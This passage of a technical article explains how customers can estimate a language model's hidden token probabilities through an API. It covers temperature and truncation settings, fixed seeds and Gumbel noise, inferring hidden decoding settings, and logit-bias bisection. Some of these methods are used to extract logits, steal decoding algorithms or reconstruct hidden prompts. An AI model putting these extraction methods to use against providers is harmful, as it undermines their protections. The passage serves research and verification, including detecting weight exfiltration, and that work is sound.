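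n = (T²/s²)(e^(d/T) + 2 + e^(−d/T))

The table uses this formula with s = 0.1, which corresponds to an error of roughly 10 per cent in the ratio of the two probabilities. The figures are calculated, not measured on a model.

| Gap d | Draws at T = 1 | Draws at T = 2 | Best T | Draws at the best T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 510 | 1,700 | 0.42 | 230 |
| 5 | 15,000 | 5,700 | 2.1 | 5,700 |
| 10 | 2.2 million | 60,000 | 4.2 | 23,000 |
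| 16 | 890 million | 1.2 million | 6.7 | 58,000 |

The last row has the same gap as "Politics" and "Polit" in OpenAI's headline test. At a fixed temperature, the number of draws needed grows exponentially with the gap. At T = 1, every extra 2.3 in the gap makes B ten times rarer, so it takes about ten times as many draws. At the best temperature, the number of draws needed is about 2.28(d/s)², so doubling the gap only quadruples it.

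For a gap of d, the best temperature is d/2.4, at which A appears about 11 times as often as B. At higher temperatures, B appears more often, which reduces the error, but multiplying by a larger T increases it by more. For a gap of 10, temperature 10 takes 51,000 draws. Customers don't know the gap in advance, but they can raise the temperature in a short trial until B makes up about one draw in 12. The trial can be approximate because, for a gap of 10, any temperature from 3 to 6 takes at most 20 per cent more draws than the best one.

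### The other 100,000 tokens

High temperatures also make the rest of the vocabulary more likely. The number of draws needed is then the two-token figure divided by the combined probability of A and B, because draws of other tokens don't help estimate the ratio of A to B.

Suppose that B's logit is 10 below A's, and 100,000 other tokens have logits 20 below A's. For a standard error of 0.1 in the gap between A and B, the formula gives:

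| Temperature | Share of draws that go to other tokens | Draws needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 2.2 million |
| 1.65 | 35% | 181,000 |
| 2 | 82% | 331,000 |
| 4.2 | 99.9% | 17.8 million |

The best temperature falls to about 1.65, and the saving drops from 97-fold to 12-fold. Temperature 4.2, the best choice for two tokens, is now eight times as expensive as leaving the temperature at 1. Real logits don't fall into three groups, so the best temperature will differ between models and prefixes, but tail tokens do crowd the samples at high temperatures. *Min-k Sampling* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that above temperature 2, more than 90 per cent of what three common truncation methods let through is noise, meaning low-quality tokens from the tail.

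Some models deteriorate at much lower temperatures. La Rosa (2026), in *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, tested 13 open models at temperatures from 0.7 to 1.3. Six lost 17 to 38 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, mostly because their replies ran to the length limit or never stated an answer. The other seven lost at most 10 points. A customer who samples only the first token can ignore the text that follows, but one who needs the answer at the end of a long reply may not be able to raise the temperature at all.

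Providers can also cap the temperature. With only two tokens, a cap raises the number of draws needed when the gap is more than 2.4 times the cap. A cap of 2 still allows a large reduction in draws, because the number needed then grows with the square root of the odds. For rare tokens, there is no reduction with a cap of 1 or with models whose temperature customers can't adjust, such as GPT-6 Astra and the newer Claude models.

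### Truncation before or after temperature

If a sampler applies the temperature first, raising it can restore a token that top-p removes at a lower temperature. A top-p of 0.9 removes "star" at temperature 1. At temperature 2, "sun" and "moon" have a combined probability of 0.813, which is below 0.9, so the sampler keeps "star" as well. The customer can then measure the gap between "star" and "sun" and convert it to the gap at temperature 1. If the sampler truncates first, top-p removes "star" before the temperature has any effect.

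The order of temperature and truncation also matters for min-p, which keeps every token whose probability is at least a fixed fraction of the largest. With a fraction of 0.05, min-p keeps tokens up to 3.0 logits below the most likely token at temperature 1. At temperature 2, it keeps tokens up to 6.0 logits below if the sampler applies temperature first. Top-k keeps the same tokens in either order because temperature doesn't change their ranking. La Rosa notes that llama.cpp, a widely used open program for running models, truncates first by default.

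Truncation can help the customer by removing competing tokens. In the example with 100,000 other tokens, a top-k of 2 would leave only A and B, and the number of draws needed at temperature 4.2 would fall from 17.8 million to 23,000. A customer who controls both truncation and temperature can therefore need far fewer draws than one who controls only temperature, at least for tokens near the top of the ranking.

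### Low temperatures for near-ties

When two tokens are almost equally likely, the best temperature is low. Measuring a log-probability gap of 0.1 with a standard error of 0.01 takes about 40,000 draws at temperature 1, where the split is 52.5 to 47.5 and hard to tell from an even one. At temperature 0.042 the split is about 11 to 1, and 230 draws are enough. A temperature of 0.01 is too low, because the less likely token almost never appears and the measurement takes 22,000 draws.

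Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, prove a more general result about how sensitive the draws are to a small change in the model. For two tokens, this sensitivity is proportional to q(1 − q)/T², the quantity that determines the cost above. As T approaches zero, the sensitivity grows without limit if the logits are exactly tied, because q stays at one half. Otherwise it falls to zero, because q(1 − q) shrinks exponentially in 1/T.

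Near-ties are easy to find. Chauvin and colleagues sent one-token prompts to 131 commercial endpoints, three times each at temperature 0, and looked for prompts that produced different replies. With 1,000 prompts, they found at least one on 73 per cent of the endpoints, and a longer search that also covered reasoning models reached 78 per cent. Exact ties between real numbers should almost never occur, so Chauvin and colleagues attribute the ties to rounding and to small variations between runs of the same computation.

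If replies vary at temperature 0, the top tokens are nearly tied, but the gap between them can't be calculated because the conversion formula multiplies the log-odds by T, which is zero. Substituting a tiny positive number for T is also unsafe. Chauvin and colleagues found that many endpoints behaved differently at 0 than the trend at low temperatures implied, possibly because the providers' software treats 0 as a special case.

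A customer who can't lower the temperature setting can imitate a lower temperature, but gains nothing by it. *Continuous Autoregressive Language Models* (2025) describes a way to imitate temperature 1/n using only samples, which is to take n draws and accept the token only if all n are identical. A token with probability p passes with probability pⁿ, which is proportional to its probability at temperature 1/n. For two tokens with a log-probability gap of 0.1, imitating temperature 0.05 requires 20 identical draws, which takes about 7 million draws per accepted token. Filtering the draws this way adds no information about the gap beyond what their original counts already contain. Lowering the provider's own temperature setting does help, because it enlarges the gap before sampling adds noise.

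### Finding out which sampler produced the counts

The conversion requires the true temperature, which can't be inferred from counts at a single setting. Logits of 4, 2 and 0 at temperature 2 give the same token probabilities as logits of 2, 1 and 0 at temperature 1. If the temperature is left unset, it may not be 1. La Rosa found defaults of 1.0 in OpenAI's and Anthropic's documentation in July 2026, but 0.8 in llama.cpp and 0.6 in the settings supplied with Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Treating draws at 0.6 as draws at 1 makes every gap between logits appear 67 per cent too large.

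Customers who can request different temperatures can cheaply check whether the interface applies them. Raising the temperature from 1 to 2 should halve the log-odds between any two tokens. For "sun" and "star", the log-odds should fall from 2 to 1, and a customer can measure that drop with a standard error of 0.14 by taking 1,000 draws at each setting. If the log-odds stayed the same, that would mean the interface was not applying the setting, as Schmalbach reported for two Gemini Flash models.

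The number of distinct tokens gives evidence about truncation, once there are enough draws for every retained token to appear.

| Sampler | Distinct tokens after different prompts | Distinct tokens as the temperature rises |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | Always k | Stay at k |
| Top-p or min-p, applied after temperature | Vary | Increase |
| Top-p or min-p, applied before temperature | Vary | Stay the same |
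| No truncation | Keep increasing with more draws | Appear sooner |

Two groups published methods for inferring hidden settings in 2023, when many products added little to the few known models they were built on. Naseh, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *Stealing the Decoding Algorithms of Language Models*, used the conversion formula to find the temperature. They divided the gap between two tokens, taken from the model's own probabilities, by the observed log-odds. Their proofs are for the case where truncation follows temperature, but the formula works in either order because truncation doesn't change the ratio between the probabilities of two tokens it keeps.

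In experiments on GPT-2, 1,000 queries were too few for an acceptable temperature estimate, and 10,000 were enough. This agrees with the calculated sampling error. Even with two tokens at the ideal odds of 11 to 1, the typical error in T is 4.8 per cent after 1,000 draws and 1.5 per cent after 10,000. In one set-up with a true temperature of 0.85 and a top-k of 30, the estimate averaged 0.857. On GPT-3, eight runs of 10,000 generations gave average estimates within 0.005 of the true temperatures of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8.

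To find k, Naseh and colleagues counted the distinct tokens sampled after four prompts. They used 700 queries for a k of 30 and 8,000 for a k of 100. At temperature 0.8, a k of 100 took 20,000 queries, because the lower temperature made the least likely retained tokens even rarer. For top-p, they divided a token's probability under the model by its share of the draws, which gives the total probability that the sampler kept. In the three-token example, "sun" gives 0.665/0.731, or 0.910. That is slightly above the actual setting of 0.9, but it identifies the same set of tokens.

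The complete procedure correctly identified the type of sampler in all 100 randomly configured systems. In the worst case it took about 400,000 queries, which would have cost between $0.80 and $40 across the four versions of GPT-3. The researchers tested the procedure on their own set-ups, not on live products. They also found that a provider could distort the results by replacing one token in ten at random, which caused the procedure to estimate a temperature of 0.8 as 0.92.

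In *Reverse-Engineering Decoding Strategies Given Blackbox Access to a Language Generation System* (2023), Ippolito, Carlini and colleagues estimated k, the number of tokens a system retains, using prompts that make many tokens about equally likely, such as a request for random nouns. If the retained tokens were exactly equally likely, 2k ln k draws would very probably reveal them all, which is about 920 draws when k is 100. They sampled from two prompts until both had produced the same number of distinct tokens and every token seen had appeared at least twice, or until they reached 3,200 draws per prompt. Over 100 systems with k between 1 and 500, the estimates were within 5 of the truth in 71 to 81 per cent of cases, depending on the model. They were exactly right in 44 per cent of cases for the largest GPT-2 model but never for BLOOM-3B.

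Estimating top-p was less reliable, because it requires knowing the distribution before truncation. Ippolito and colleagues took 3,000 draws for each of two prompts and compared them with a reference model. When the target and the reference were the same small GPT-2 model, 93 per cent of estimates were within 0.05 of the true value, but this fell to 23 per cent when the target was GPT-3 Davinci and the reference stayed the same. For ChatGPT they estimated a top-p of 0.81 from 115 to 500 samples on each of four prompts, but could not verify it. When they asked ChatGPT to roll a twenty-sided die, only 14 of the 20 numbers appeared. Truncation may have removed the other six, or the model may assign more probability to certain numbers.

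They left top-p combined with an unknown temperature unsolved, because changing the temperature also changes the reference distribution. They also warn that a cache of old replies, or a service that sends queries to several different models, could produce counts that look like truncation. *Estimating Text Temperature with Language Models* (2026) estimates the temperature of finished texts, but it also relies on a language model's logits. An outsider has no such reference for a new closed model with no related public model, so these methods can find k but not the temperature or top-p. The test that compares two requested temperatures needs no reference, but it works only where the provider still lets users set the temperature.

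### Could temperature reveal all the logits?

Carlini and colleagues suggested in 2024 that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings might leak logits through a series of queries, but they didn't test the idea, and no published experiment appears to have tested it since.

Sampling at a high temperature would probably work for the leading tokens. If a customer sets top-k to 20 and the temperature to 5, and the twentieth token is 10 logits below the first, the customer needs at most about 400,000 draws to measure every token's gap to the first with a standard error of 0.1 or less. The result would approximate the list of 20 log-probabilities that some interfaces return in a single reply.

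Recovering the whole logit vector takes far more draws than measuring a few tokens. At temperature 10, with the distribution over 100,000 tokens nearly flat, each token appears about once in 100,000 draws. Estimating every logit with a standard error of 0.1 takes about a billion draws for one prefix. Finding the width of a model like Pythia 1.4B takes more than 2,048 prefixes, or about 2 trillion draws, and errors of that size might still hide the pattern that reveals the width. Temperature control greatly reduces the number of draws needed to measure a few chosen tokens, but it does not make stealing a model's final layer practical.

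## Do fixed seeds help or hinder the estimate?

Repeating a request with the same seed gives the customer almost no new information, because the seed fixes which token appears. But a customer who can calculate the random numbers each seed produces could, in principle, estimate a token's probability with far fewer queries than by counting how often the token appears.

### How a sampler turns noise into a token

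A sampler is a fixed function of the logits and some noise. The noise comes from a pseudorandom generator, which turns a seed into numbers that look random. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a generator that takes both the seed and the token's position in the reply, so each position gets its own noise.

Inverse-transform sampling uses one random number per token. The sampler puts the vocabulary in some order and gives each token an interval as long as its probability. It then draws a number u between 0 and 1 and returns the token whose interval contains u. In the three-token example at temperature 1, "sun" covers 0 to 0.665, "moon" covers 0.665 to 0.910, and "star" covers the rest, so a u of 0.72 returns "moon".

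Gumbel-max sampling draws a uniform random number uᵢ for each token i in the vocabulary and converts it into noise gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ). It multiplies the noise by the temperature, adds the result to the token's logit, and returns the token with the highest total. If the uniform numbers for "sun", "moon" and "star" are 0.5, 0.9 and 0.3, the noise is 0.37, 2.25 and −0.19, the totals are 2.37, 3.25 and −0.19, and the sampler again returns "moon".

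The second method gives each token its correct probability. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) rearranges the formula to show that, at temperature 1, the token with the highest total is the one with the smallest value of −ln(uᵢ)/pᵢ. *TextSeal* (2026) restates the rest of the proof. Each of these values behaves like the waiting time for an independent event that happens at rate pᵢ. Because the rates add up to 1, event i happens first with probability pᵢ.

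Both methods are widely used. Rinberg and colleagues list Ollama and Hugging Face's software as using inverse-transform sampling, and vLLM, a popular open program for serving models, as using Gumbel-max.

### Repeating one request with one seed

If the logits stay the same, a fixed seed returns the same token every time. A thousand queries with a u of 0.72 would all return "moon", and a customer who mistook them for independent draws would estimate its probability as 1 instead of 0.245. To get independent draws, the customer must change the seed with each query or leave it unset. LangChain, which makes software for building on language models, documents a random seed as the default for Google's models.

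A fixed seed doesn't guarantee the same reply each time. OpenAI promises only that outputs will "mostly be identical" when the seed, the other settings and an identifier for the server configuration all match. Microsoft warns its Azure customers that some variation is not uncommon and that longer replies tend to vary more.

Much of this variation comes from rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, adding 0.4 to 100 twice gives 100, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two 0.4s together first and then adding 100 gives 101. The order of additions depends on the server's hardware and on how many other customers' requests the server is processing at the same time. In mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some parts of the network, other customers' text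 can also affect which parts process a token.

When two tokens are nearly tied, these tiny differences can change which one is chosen, and that changes the text that follows. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which 1,000 identical greedy requests to Qwen3-235B, a large open model, produced 80 different replies.

Rinberg and colleagues sent one prompt to OpenAI's GPT-4o mini 1,000 times with the same seed. They merged the replies into a tree that branches wherever two replies diverge. About 95 per cent of the points in the tree had one continuation, 5 per cent had two, and 0.2 per cent had more. When they ran Llama 3.1 8B on vLLM themselves, only 0.2 per cent of the points branched. The branching percentages probably understate the variation, because a point that only one reply reaches can't branch.

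Counting how often each token appears under one fixed seed would give the wrong probabilities. If the random number u were almost exactly 0.665, rounding might make "sun" and "moon" appear about equally often, although "sun" is 2.7 times as likely. If u were 0.3, "sun" would appear every time.

### Using the same seeds for two requests

Fixed seeds are useful for comparing two similar requests. Suppose rewording a question raises a token's probability from 0.30 to 0.32, and the customer wants to measure the difference with a standard error of 0.005. With independent draws, the variances of the two results add to 0.428 per pair, so the customer needs about 17,000 pairs.

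Suppose the customer sends both versions with the same seed and uses a new seed for each pair. If the sampler uses the inverse transform and the token comes first in its order, the two results differ only when u falls between 0.30 and 0.32, which happens in 2 per cent of pairs. The variance falls to 0.0196 and the number of pairs needed to about 780. The customer doesn't need to know u, only that the same seed produces the same u for both requests. The reduction is smaller if the rewording also changes the probabilities of tokens earlier in the order.

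Statisticians call this use of shared noise common random numbers, and *Scoring What Matters* (2026) cites work on it from 1992. Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, apply it to comparisons between models. They show that the variance of the difference between two models' scores is larger with independent noise than with shared noise by twice the covariance of the scores under shared noise. Sharing noise therefore reduces the variance when the same noise tends to make both models right or both wrong. For Gumbel-max sampling and single-token answers, they prove that this happens if the two models' probabilities are close enough. Two wordings of one request would often meet a similar condition.

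In experiments with Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, shared noise reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75 per cent. *Cord* (2026) proves that when settings are drawn at random from one distribution, sharing noise can never increase the variance of the comparison.

Using the same seeds for two models makes them share sampling noise. This leaves each model's own probabilities unchanged, so the average difference between the models stays the same, but it changes which replies appear together. When Corvelo Benz and colleagues had a judge choose the better of two replies, shared and independent noise gave different win rates. With more than two models, even the ranking can change, however many samples the researchers take. A customer can therefore safely use shared seeds to measure a difference in probability, but not how often one model's replies beat the other's.

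### Noise that the customer can calculate

If the customer can calculate the noise, each reply puts limits on the probabilities. If u is 0.72 and the reply is "moon", then "sun" has a probability of at most 0.72, and "sun" and "moon" together have more than 0.72. In the Gumbel-max example, "moon" won with noise of 2.25 against 0.37 for "sun", so the logit of "sun" is at most 1.88 higher than that of "moon", and the true gap is 1. Each Gumbel-max reply gives such a limit for every other token in the vocabulary, but most of the limits are loose.

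As an example of the possible saving, suppose a token has a probability of 0.3 and the customer wants to estimate it to within 0.001. The numbers below are calculated, not measured on a model. They assume that the customer knows the generator and the token order, that the logits never vary, and that the sampler uses the inverse transform at temperature 1 without truncation. The token comes first in the order, so its interval runs from 0 to 0.3.

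For a token with probability 0.3, counting needs 210,000 draws to reach a standard error of 0.001. A customer who knows the uniform number u behind each draw can instead find the value of u at which the output changes. Every u below 0.3 returns the token and every u above it returns something else, so the probability must lie between the largest u that returned the token and the smallest that didn't. After 1,000 draws, the gap between the two averages about 0.002, and its midpoint is within 0.001 of the true probability about 86 per cent of the time.

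A customer who can also choose the seeds can get a much better estimate. Before sending a query, the customer calculates the u that each seed produces and picks a seed with a u close to 0.5. The reply is some other token, so the probability is at most 0.5. A seed with a u near 0.25 returns the token, so the probability is above 0.25. The next two seeds, near 0.375 and 0.3125, both return other tokens. Each query halves the remaining range, which after ten queries runs from 0.2998 to 0.3008. The same halving search works with logit bias where a provider offers it.

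| What the customer has | Queries to get within 0.001 | Queries to get within 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent draws only | 210,000 | 21 million |
| Known uniform numbers | About 1,000 | About 10,000 |
| Known uniform numbers and a choice of seed | About 10 | About 13 |

A token in the middle of the sampling order has two unknown boundaries, while a token at either end has only one. With known random numbers, estimating the middle token's probability therefore takes about 40 per cent more draws for the same standard error. A binary search takes about twice as many queries.

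For rare tokens, choosing the seed matters more than knowing the Gumbel noise. In OpenAI's headline test, estimating the probability of "Polit" by counting takes 890 million draws for a 10 per cent error. Knowing the noise would reduce this only to about 63 million, because most seeds would still return "Politics", which puts a very loose limit on the probability of "Polit".

If the customer can choose the seed, they can search for noise that strongly favours "Polit" before sending any query. If the gap between the two logits is between 0 and 20, eight queries narrow it to a range of about 0.08. The hardest query needs a seed whose noise favours "Polit" by 17.5, and about one seed in 40 million does this. Most of the computation moves from the provider's servers to the customer's computer. The random number generator may limit this method. If its uniform numbers have only 24 random bits,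 they are spaced 0.00000006 apart, which is about half the probability of "Polit".

### Checking a provider with known seeds

Researchers already use known seeds to check whether a provider ran the model it advertised. They compute the logits with their own copy of the model, then test whether those logits and the seed produce the returned token. A customer estimating probabilities would use the returned token and the noise generated from the seed to solve the same inequalities for the unknown logits.

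In Karvonen and colleagues' method, a verifier runs the prompt and the provider's reply through its own copy of the model in a single pass. It then regenerates the Gumbel noise from the seed to find which token should have been sampled at each position. If the provider returned a different token, the verifier measures how far that token's score falls below the expected token's. A small gap suggests rounding, while a large one suggests a different model or setting. The verifier limits extreme gaps and averages them over many tokens.

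The tests used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, with 2,000 prompts and replies of up to 512 tokens. When an honest provider used the right seed, 95 to 100 per cent of tokens matched, depending on the model, hardware and software. With the wrong seed, 76 to 85 per cent still matched, because many tokens in ordinary text are almost certain.

The method was very good at detecting 4-bit quantization, which stores a model's weights with less precision to save memory. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, a batch of 300 tokens from the quantized model had a higher average shortfall than an honest batch about 99.9 per cent of the time. A change of temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 was much harder to detect. When honest results were pooled from different hardware, even a batch of 10,000 tokens at the changed temperature had the higher average shortfall only 77 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for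 guessing. A score that emphasized rare large shortfalls did better on similarly subtle faults.

Averaging the log-probabilities of the returned tokens works without the seed, but Karvonen and colleagues found that it takes about 5 to 10 times as many samples to detect faults such as quantization. A dishonest provider can also defeat it by adjusting the temperature until the average looks right. Known seeds prevent this because they leave very few tokens that an honest provider could have returned.

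Rinberg and colleagues use the same idea to detect theft of a model's weights. An attacker who controls a company's server could hide pieces of the weights in the model's replies by choosing particular tokens. To catch this, a separate trusted server reruns a random selection of replies with the recorded seeds. To avoid detection, the attacker must then choose only tokens that rounding could plausibly have produced, and about 2 per cent of positions offer more than one.

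The tests covered four open models and 500 prompts, with replies of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the check limited hidden data to under 0.5 per cent of what the replies could otherwise carry. The paper calculates that stealing a one-terabyte model would take over 200 days instead of about one. It gives the false-alarm rate inconsistently, as 0.01 in the abstract and 0.01 per cent in the list of contributions.

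### How rounding blurs the inequalities

The ten-query estimate depends on the logits being the same on every run. If rounding moves the boundary between two tokens from run to run, a value of u near the boundary will produce one token on some runs and the other on the rest, and the customer may discard the wrong half of the range.

Results from Karvonen and colleagues give a rough estimate of how far the boundary moves. On Llama 3.1 8B, about 24 per cent of tokens differed with the wrong seed and about 0.6 per cent with the right one. For two tokens with probabilities q and 1 − q, independent draws differ with probability 2q(1 − q). With the same seed, changing the gap between their logits by a small amount δ changes the draw with probability about q(1 − q)δ, which is δ/2 times the probability for independent draws. The ratio of 0.6 to 24 therefore implies a typical δ of about 0.05.

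A shift of 0.05 in the logits moves a probability of 0.3 by about 0.01, so the halving search would become unreliable after six or seven queries. The customer could continue by repeating queries near the boundary and averaging the results. If the rounding errors are independent, getting within 0.001 would take a few hundred queries with chosen seeds and several thousand with known ones, still far below 210,000. Spreading requests over different types of chip could cause larger shifts. When Qwen3-30B-A3B ran on one type of graphics processor and the verifier ran on another, nearly 3 per cent of tokens differed, which implies a δ of about 0.35.

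### Would this work on a commercial interface?

No published research appears to have recovered a commercial model's hidden probabilities from known seeds. Karvonen and colleagues tested five public providers of Llama 3.1 8B, but at temperature 0, where the noise has no effect and the verifier doesn't need a seed.

The main obstacle is that the customer has to reproduce the provider's sampler exactly. A seed such as 42 is useless without the program that turns it into noise, and even a small difference in software can make the customer's noise differ from the provider's. Rinberg and colleagues note that Ollama doesn't draw a random number when truncation leaves only one token, so an outsider who assumes it does would get the wrong noise for every later position in the reply. Many providers also speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model proposes tokens for the large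 one to accept or reject, and this changes how the sampler uses its random numbers.

Programs such as vLLM have public sampling code and accept a seed with each request. But they mostly serve open models, whose logits anyone with suitable hardware can calculate directly. The method would be most useful against a company that runs a private model on open software and lets customers set the seed.

Seeds may also be disappearing from the largest interfaces. OpenAI's *Advanced usage* still described them for its Chat Completions interface in June 2026, but a user on the company's forum reports in *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?* that OpenAI has deprecated the setting in that interface and doesn't offer it in the Responses interface. Karvonen and colleagues want providers to accept seeds so that customers can check the service, but Rinberg and colleagues, who include several of the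 same people, advise against letting users set seeds because doing so could help information leak.

### A secret seed derived from the request

A provider could also calculate the noise from a secret key and the text of the request. Rinberg and colleagues propose a version in which the noise for each token depends on a secret key, a seed and all the text so far. If the provider also derives the seed from the request, the same request always produces the same noise. Apart from rounding differences, every repetition would then return the same token, and the customer couldn't turn that token into an inequality without the key.

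A sampler that derives its noise from the request looks like greedy decoding to the customer, because repeating the same request returns the same token. The customer could tell them apart by making several trivial changes to the request. Greedy decoding would usually keep returning the same token, while the sampler would make a new draw after each change.

Rewording the request produces new draws despite a fixed seed, but they come from the wrong distribution because each rewording has its own token probabilities. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.30 after the original request but an average of 0.27 over the rewordings. As the customer adds rewordings, the estimate will approach 0.27 instead of 0.30. After about 220 draws, the random error is as small as this fixed error of 0.03, so further queries add little. The customer also can't measure the fixed error, because the original request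 returns the same draw each time.

Some watermarks, such as one described in *TextSeal*, use a narrower version of this method that calculates Gumbel-max noise from only the last few tokens. Changing an earlier part of the request then alters the logits but not the noise, so the customer doesn't get a fresh draw. In a chat interface, the last tokens before the reply may be fixed markers that the provider adds. If the watermark used only those markers, the first token of every reply would have the same noise, however the customer worded the request.

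## What can logit bias reveal when no scores are returned?

Logit bias is easier to use than known seeds, which require the customer to reproduce the provider's sampler. The customer adds a number to a token's logit and checks whether the reply changes. With about ten queries, the customer can estimate the probability of a token that would otherwise appear once in millions of draws.

### Finding a gap by halving

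Under greedy decoding, the reply is always the token with the highest logit. If another token's logit is d lower, adding a bias to that token changes the reply only once the bias exceeds d. The bias at which the reply changes therefore gives the difference between the two logits. In the three-token example, a bias of 2 makes the logit of "star" equal to that of "sun".

Bisection can find this bias, just as it finds a token's boundary with chosen seeds. If the gap is between 0 and B, the first bias to try is B/2. Each query halves the range, so narrowing it to a width of e takes log₂(B/e) queries. For B = 100, the largest bias OpenAI allows, and e = 0.1, that is log₂ 1,000 ≈ 9.97, which rounds up to ten queries.

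In OpenAI's headline test, the logit for "Polit" was about 16 below the logit for "Politics". The model would return "Polit" with a bias of 50 or 25, so the gap must be below 25. It would return "Politics" at 12.5, "Polit" at 18.75 and "Politics" at 15.625. Five more queries would narrow the range for the gap to between 15.92 and 16.02. Counting samples at temperature 1 would take about 890 million draws for similar accuracy. Ten queries is the minimum for this precision when biasing one token, because each reply has two possible outcomes and it takes ten replies to distinguish 1,024 ranges.

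Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, used this search to obtain probabilities for reconstructing hidden prompts. Carlini and colleagues describe the same method and cite *Language Model Inversion* as concurrent work. Morris's version starts with a small bias and doubles it until the token ranks first, so the customer doesn't need to know the largest possible gap. On a simulated interface to Llama-2, an open model, it recovered useful probabilities with fewer queries than random sampling. *Language Model Inversion* attributes this to the information in very unlikely words, which random sampling almost never produces.

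They also say the only foolproof way to protect a hidden prompt is to return text alone and set the temperature to 0. This can be true only if customers can't set logit bias, because temperature 0 is the setting the halving search needs.

To convert a token's gap d into a log-probability, the customer subtracts d from the leader's log-probability. The customer can estimate the leader's probability from a few hundred draws at temperature 1, or calculate it from the gaps of all tokens. For gaps of 0, 1 and 2, the leader, "sun", has probability 1/(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻²), or 0.665.

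The search can also approximate the list of 20 log-probabilities that some interfaces return. Banning the most likely remaining token each time with a bias of −100 reveals the top 20 tokens in 20 queries, and measuring the 19 gaps between them takes another 190 queries. With a high temperature and top-k truncation, the same list could take up to 400,000 draws.

If a token's logit is more than 100 below the highest, a bias of 100 can't make it the top token. The customer can also lower the logits of the leading tokens, but Carlini and colleagues rarely needed to, because for most models every token was within 100 of the highest on their prompts. Rounding is a more common problem. The logits of Llama 3.1 8B appear to vary by about 0.05 between runs, so a customer would have to repeat queries to measure a gap much more precisely than 0.1.

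### When the replies are random

Logit bias also helps when the provider fixes the temperature at 1. If the customer gives "Polit" a bias of 16, "Polit" and "Politics" each appear in about half the draws. For two equally likely tokens, the log-odds have variance 4/n after n draws, so a standard error of 0.1 takes 400 draws. The customer then adds the known bias to the measured log-odds to get the original gap. As long as the bias makes the two tokens about equally likely, 400 draws are enough whether the original gap was 1 or 50.

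The customer can find a bias that roughly balances the tokens by binary search, with a few draws at each step. While the bias is far from the gap, nearly every draw gives the same token, so a few draws are enough to tell which way to adjust it. The balance can be approximate because an error of 1 in the bias raises the number of draws needed only from 400 to about 510.

Some draws may still return other tokens. The customer can prevent this by adding the same large bias to both chosen tokens, which leaves the gap between their logits unchanged. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (2026) adds 50 to the answers "A" and "B" on four open models. Every reply was one of the two letters and matched the decision calculated from the model's own logits.

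Balancing can also recover a token that truncation would remove. If the sampler adds the bias before it truncates, "Polit" has about half the probability, so a top-p of 0.99 keeps it.

If the customer can also lower the temperature, the number of draws for a balanced pair falls to 4T²/s², where T is the temperature and s is the standard error. For example, a standard error of 0.1 takes 100 draws at temperature 0.5. The pair must be balanced more precisely at lower temperatures, and as the temperature approaches zero the method becomes the halving search.

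### Biasing hundreds of tokens at once

Measuring every gap in a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens by simple halving takes about a million queries for one prefix. Carlini and colleagues reduced that number by biasing many tokens in each query. OpenAI's interface allowed up to 300 per query at the time.

If the reply is token k, token k's logit plus its bias must be at least as large as the same sum for every other token. One reply therefore gives hundreds of inequalities. Suppose the customer adds 2 to both "moon" and "star", and the reply is "moon". The logit of "moon" is then at most 2 below that of "sun", and the logit of "star" is no higher than that of "moon". If the customer adds only 0.5 to "moon" in a second query and the reply is "sun", the logit of "moon" is at least 0.5 below that of "sun". The same must be true of "star", although the second query did not bias it.

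After each reply, a program combines all the inequalities to find the smallest and largest possible gap for every token. In the first version, the next query uses biases that would produce a tie if every logit were in the middle of its possible range. The tokens with the widest ranges are then returned too often, so the replies give little information about the others.

The better version chooses biases as if each logit were close to the top of its range, about 98 per cent of the way up when there are 300 tokens. If each logit is equally likely to be anywhere in its range, the chance that all 300 are below these points is 0.981³⁰⁰, or about 1 in 301. The model then returns the original top token about as often as it would if all 301 tokens had equal chances, so the reply is harder to predict and therefore more informative.

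Carlini and colleagues compared these methods with attacks that also use log-probabilities. They measured precision as the number of bits on which the true and recovered logits agree. On the scale they use for their theoretical minimum, 7 bits correspond to an error of about 0.008 and 18 bits to about 0.000004. The last column shows the results of their formula, explained below, for 300 biased tokens and a range of 100.

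| Method | Log-probabilities returned | Bits of precision | Queries per logit | Minimum queries per logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple halving | None | 7.2 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| Many tokens, middle of each range | None | 15.7 | 5.4 | 2.7 |
| Many tokens, near the top of each range | None | 18.0 | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Four tokens compared with the leader | Top 5 | 23.0 | 0.25 | Formula does not apply |

In the last method, a large bias moves four chosen tokens into the top five alongside the model's most likely token. The customer reads all five log-probabilities, subtracts the bias from the four chosen tokens, and learns from one query how far each is from the most likely token. Without log-probabilities, the best method takes about 15 times as many queries and is less precise.

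The three methods without log-probabilities assume greedy replies. Carlini and colleagues used the top-5 method to attack OpenAI's production models because it was the cheapest and most precise. The 18-bit figure therefore shows what is possible when the logits are stable, and a commercial server may not reach it.

Biasing many tokens at once helps much less when the replies are random. Suppose the customer balances 300 tokens so that each appears in about one draw in 300. Measuring every token's gap to the leader with a standard error of 0.1 then takes about 60,000 draws, or 200 per token. Measuring the tokens one at a time would take only twice as many.

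### The smallest possible number of queries

A reply is one of the l tokens in the vocabulary, so it provides at most log₂ l bits of information, however well the customer chooses the biases. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the limit is 16.6 bits.

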